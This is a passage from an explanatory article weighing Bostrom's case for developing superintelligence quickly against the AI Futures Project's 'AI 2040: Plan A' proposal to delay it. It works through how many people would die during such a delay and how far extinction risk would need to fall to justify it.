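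Häggström also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way to retreat. The paper makes a striking case for speed, but if critics call it reckless, Bostrom can answer that it only explores one moral view. In the online discussion, where others made similar complaints, Bostrom said that this view was not necessarily right but might be part of a more complex morality. He added that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. That is probably true, but governments also give some weight to future people, as when they plan for nuclear waste that will outlast everyone now alive.

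### The proposal to wait until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the plan as slowing development so that the world is ready when superintelligence arrives. The plan calls for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research, according to Semafor. In an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe about a decade of slower and more transparent development, which would give researchers time to make AI reliably follow human intentions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the plan a wish list rather than a prediction.

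The length of the delay depends on when superintelligence would otherwise arrive. In November the AI Futures Project forecast that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would happen in 2027. If superintelligence arrived that same year, the plan would delay it by about 13 years. At the current death rate, roughly 800 million people would die in that time, about 10% of the world's population. If Bostrom is right about what success would bring, nearly all of them would lose the chance of a very long life.

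That is a high projection of the harm the plan itself would cause, because it assumes that superintelligence would immediately end most deaths worldwide. The plan also allows slower development to continue, so weaker AI could still help produce new medicines during the delay. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against aging would justify a longer wait, because fewer people would die in the meantime.

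Even if the harm is that high, the delay could save more lives than are lost during it. Suppose the risk in 2027 is 20%. Launching then gives a person alive today an 80% chance of reaching the long life. Someone who waits has about a 90% chance of surviving until 2040, so waiting is better if the risk has fallen below about 11% by then, a decline of only about 4.5% a year. With the 2.5% death rate in Bostrom's model, however, only about 72% of people would survive the wait, so waiting would be worse even if it removed the risk entirely.

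The initial risk matters just as much. If it is 3%, the median expert estimate of AI-caused extinction in the 2022 forecasting tournament, a 13-year delay can't be worthwhile on Bostrom's values, because it would remove at most a 3% risk while 10% of people died during the delay. If future generations count for much, a far smaller reduction in the risk would justify it.

The same method gives a very different result for Anthropic's delay. If it postponed superintelligence by three days, about 510,000 people would die in that time. But the delay would save more people than that if the extra safety work lowered the chance of extinction by just over 0.006 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change, but a 13-year delay would need a much larger reduction, which would be harder to achieve.

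The calculations for 2040 also assume that the pause works as planned. Researchers could use the extra years to reduce the risk if the United States and China both complied, but if one side cheated, the world might get the less careful developer's AI first. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.
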